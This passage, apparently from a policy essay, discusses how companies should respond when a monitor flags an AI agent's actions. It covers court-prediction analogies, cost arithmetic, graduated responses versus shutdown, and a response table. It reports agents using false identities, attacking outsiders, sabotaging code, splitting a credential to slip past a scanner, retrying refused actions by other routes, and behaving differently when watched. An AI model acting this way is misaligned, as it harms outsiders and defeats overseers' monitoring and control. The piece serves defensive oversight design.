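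Even good training leaves faults for the monitor to find. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The company also has to limit what the current model can do until retraining is finished.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

Unlike two defendants with the same risk score, two sessions of the same AI model are copies and probably share any fault. One confirmed case is therefore evidence about every session in which the model has similar access, whereas one defendant missing court is little evidence about another. If all 100 harmful sessions in the invented example had the same cause, the company could find and fix it from a single correct flag. That might prevent nearly all of the harm, including harm from the 10 sessions that the monitor misses.

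Copies also allow experiments that no court could run. AISI could restart the same agent from the same moment many times, but nobody can send the same defendant to the same hearing both with and without a reminder. In Imai and colleagues' terms for defendants, Mythos 5 was "hopeless" when it got only clarifications and mostly "preventable" when it got a direct order. A company can choose a response by replaying a flagged session in the same way, if the simulation is realistic enough.

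The same similarity can weaken a second check, because a monitor that is a copy of the agent may accept the same bad argument. A different model is probably safer but may not be enough, since all the models AISI questioned about the maintainer gave some invalid justifications.

Agents can also adapt quickly to a mild response. The Mythos 5 agent reacted to the student's warning by creating a new fake identity, and OpenAI's long-running model split a password-like credential into pieces after a scanner blocked it. A defendant has little reason to look for a way around a text message, but an agent may learn from each refusal what the monitor can detect. A second attempt at a refused action should therefore lead to a stronger response than the first.

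An agent can delete a database in seconds, whereas courts usually have weeks between a prediction and the event. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI's security team discovered the July incident from unusual data transfers. By then, the agents had already acted against outsiders.

The largest difference between stopping an AI agent and jailing a person is moral. The objection that a state may never lock someone up only to prevent a future offense doesn't apply to stopping a program. A company can reasonably stop a hundred sessions to catch one harmful one, even though jailing a hundred people to prevent one missed court date would be indefensible.

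Still, a needless stop can cost much more than 50 if a business depends on the agent. In the invented example, stopping every flagged session does more harm than good once a needless stop costs more than 180. At a cost of 200, that policy loses about 200,000, while the second check still saves 1.6 million.

### Graduated responses or immediate shutdown

The enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion, but an operator can start by briefly pausing an AI agent, because a short pause does little harm, and then relax the restriction as the evidence improves. UK AISI did this on a larger scale after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI was ready to resume most of its testing about two months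 after disclosing the incident.

Graduated responses are most useful when most flags are false and the possible harm is modest. Users who lose their work to false alarms may switch the monitor off or move to a product without one. A company can also learn whether a flag was right by letting the session continue. If it stops every flagged session, it can't learn what would have happened, just as a court that jails every high-risk defendant can't learn what those defendants would have done if released.

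The case for an immediate stop is strongest when one mistake could do great or permanent harm. An agent that is deliberately evading controls can use the time between a warning and the next step to hide what it has done. A graduated system also depends on people or monitors that can detect at each step whether the agent has really changed its behavior.

That ability seems to be declining. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Models also sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to the same article.

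Shutting an agent down at the first flag can't help with sessions that the monitor never flags. Suppose the monitor in the example catches only 45 of the 100 harmful sessions and raises as many false alarms as before. Stopping every flagged session then saves 400,000, and the second check saves 820,000. Both figures are much lower than before, but the second check is still better.

A weaker monitor mainly increases the value of limits that apply to every session, such as no internet access. For a company that already used the second check, a limit that prevented half of the harmful sessions would be worth about 0.15 per session with the good monitor and about 0.57 with the weak one. Weaker oversight favors stopping the agent immediately only if the second check gets worse. In the example, the second check would have to miss more than a quarter of the correct flags.

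Most companies should therefore write a short list of actions that lead to an immediate stop, and respond to other flags in steps. The list should include actions against outsiders and attempts to evade the monitor, because these can do harm that is hard to undo and suggest that a milder response won't work.

### A response table for one coding agent

The table below applies this to an invented agent that edits a company's private code and runs tests. It can install software from an approved list but has no access to customer data or the open internet. A monitor checks risky actions before they run. The time limits are suggestions that a company should adjust to its own costs.

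If more than one row applies, the most severe one takes precedence. Whoever reviews a stopped session should also look for anything the agent left behind. In AISI's simulations, models that gave up the attack typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

| Event | Immediate response | Who decides what happens next | When the agent may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits files unrelated to the task | Refuse the edit and restate the task | Nobody | At once |
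| Looks for another way in after an access error | Hold the action and ask whether to grant access | User | After the user answers, working only on other steps until then |
| Tries to delete data or install unapproved software | Hold the action for a second check by a different model | Second monitor, then the user if it is unsure | Once the check clears the action |
| Tries to send code or a password outside the company | Block the action and pause the session | Security staff, within 30 minutes | After staff find a harmless cause and replace any exposed password |
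| Tries a refused action by another route or hides it from the monitor | End the session and save its records | Security staff, the same day | Only in a new session with fewer permissions |
| Contacts an outsider under a false identity or attacks an outside system | End the session and cut off all its access | Security staff, at once | Not until staff have repaired the damage and diagnosed the cause |
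| Staff confirm a serious fault in any session | Remove the relevant permission from every session of that model | Head of security | After the model passes replays of the incident and tests it has not trained on |
| The fault recurs despite the narrower permissions | Withdraw the model and use an older one | Senior management | After retraining and a new round of separate audits |
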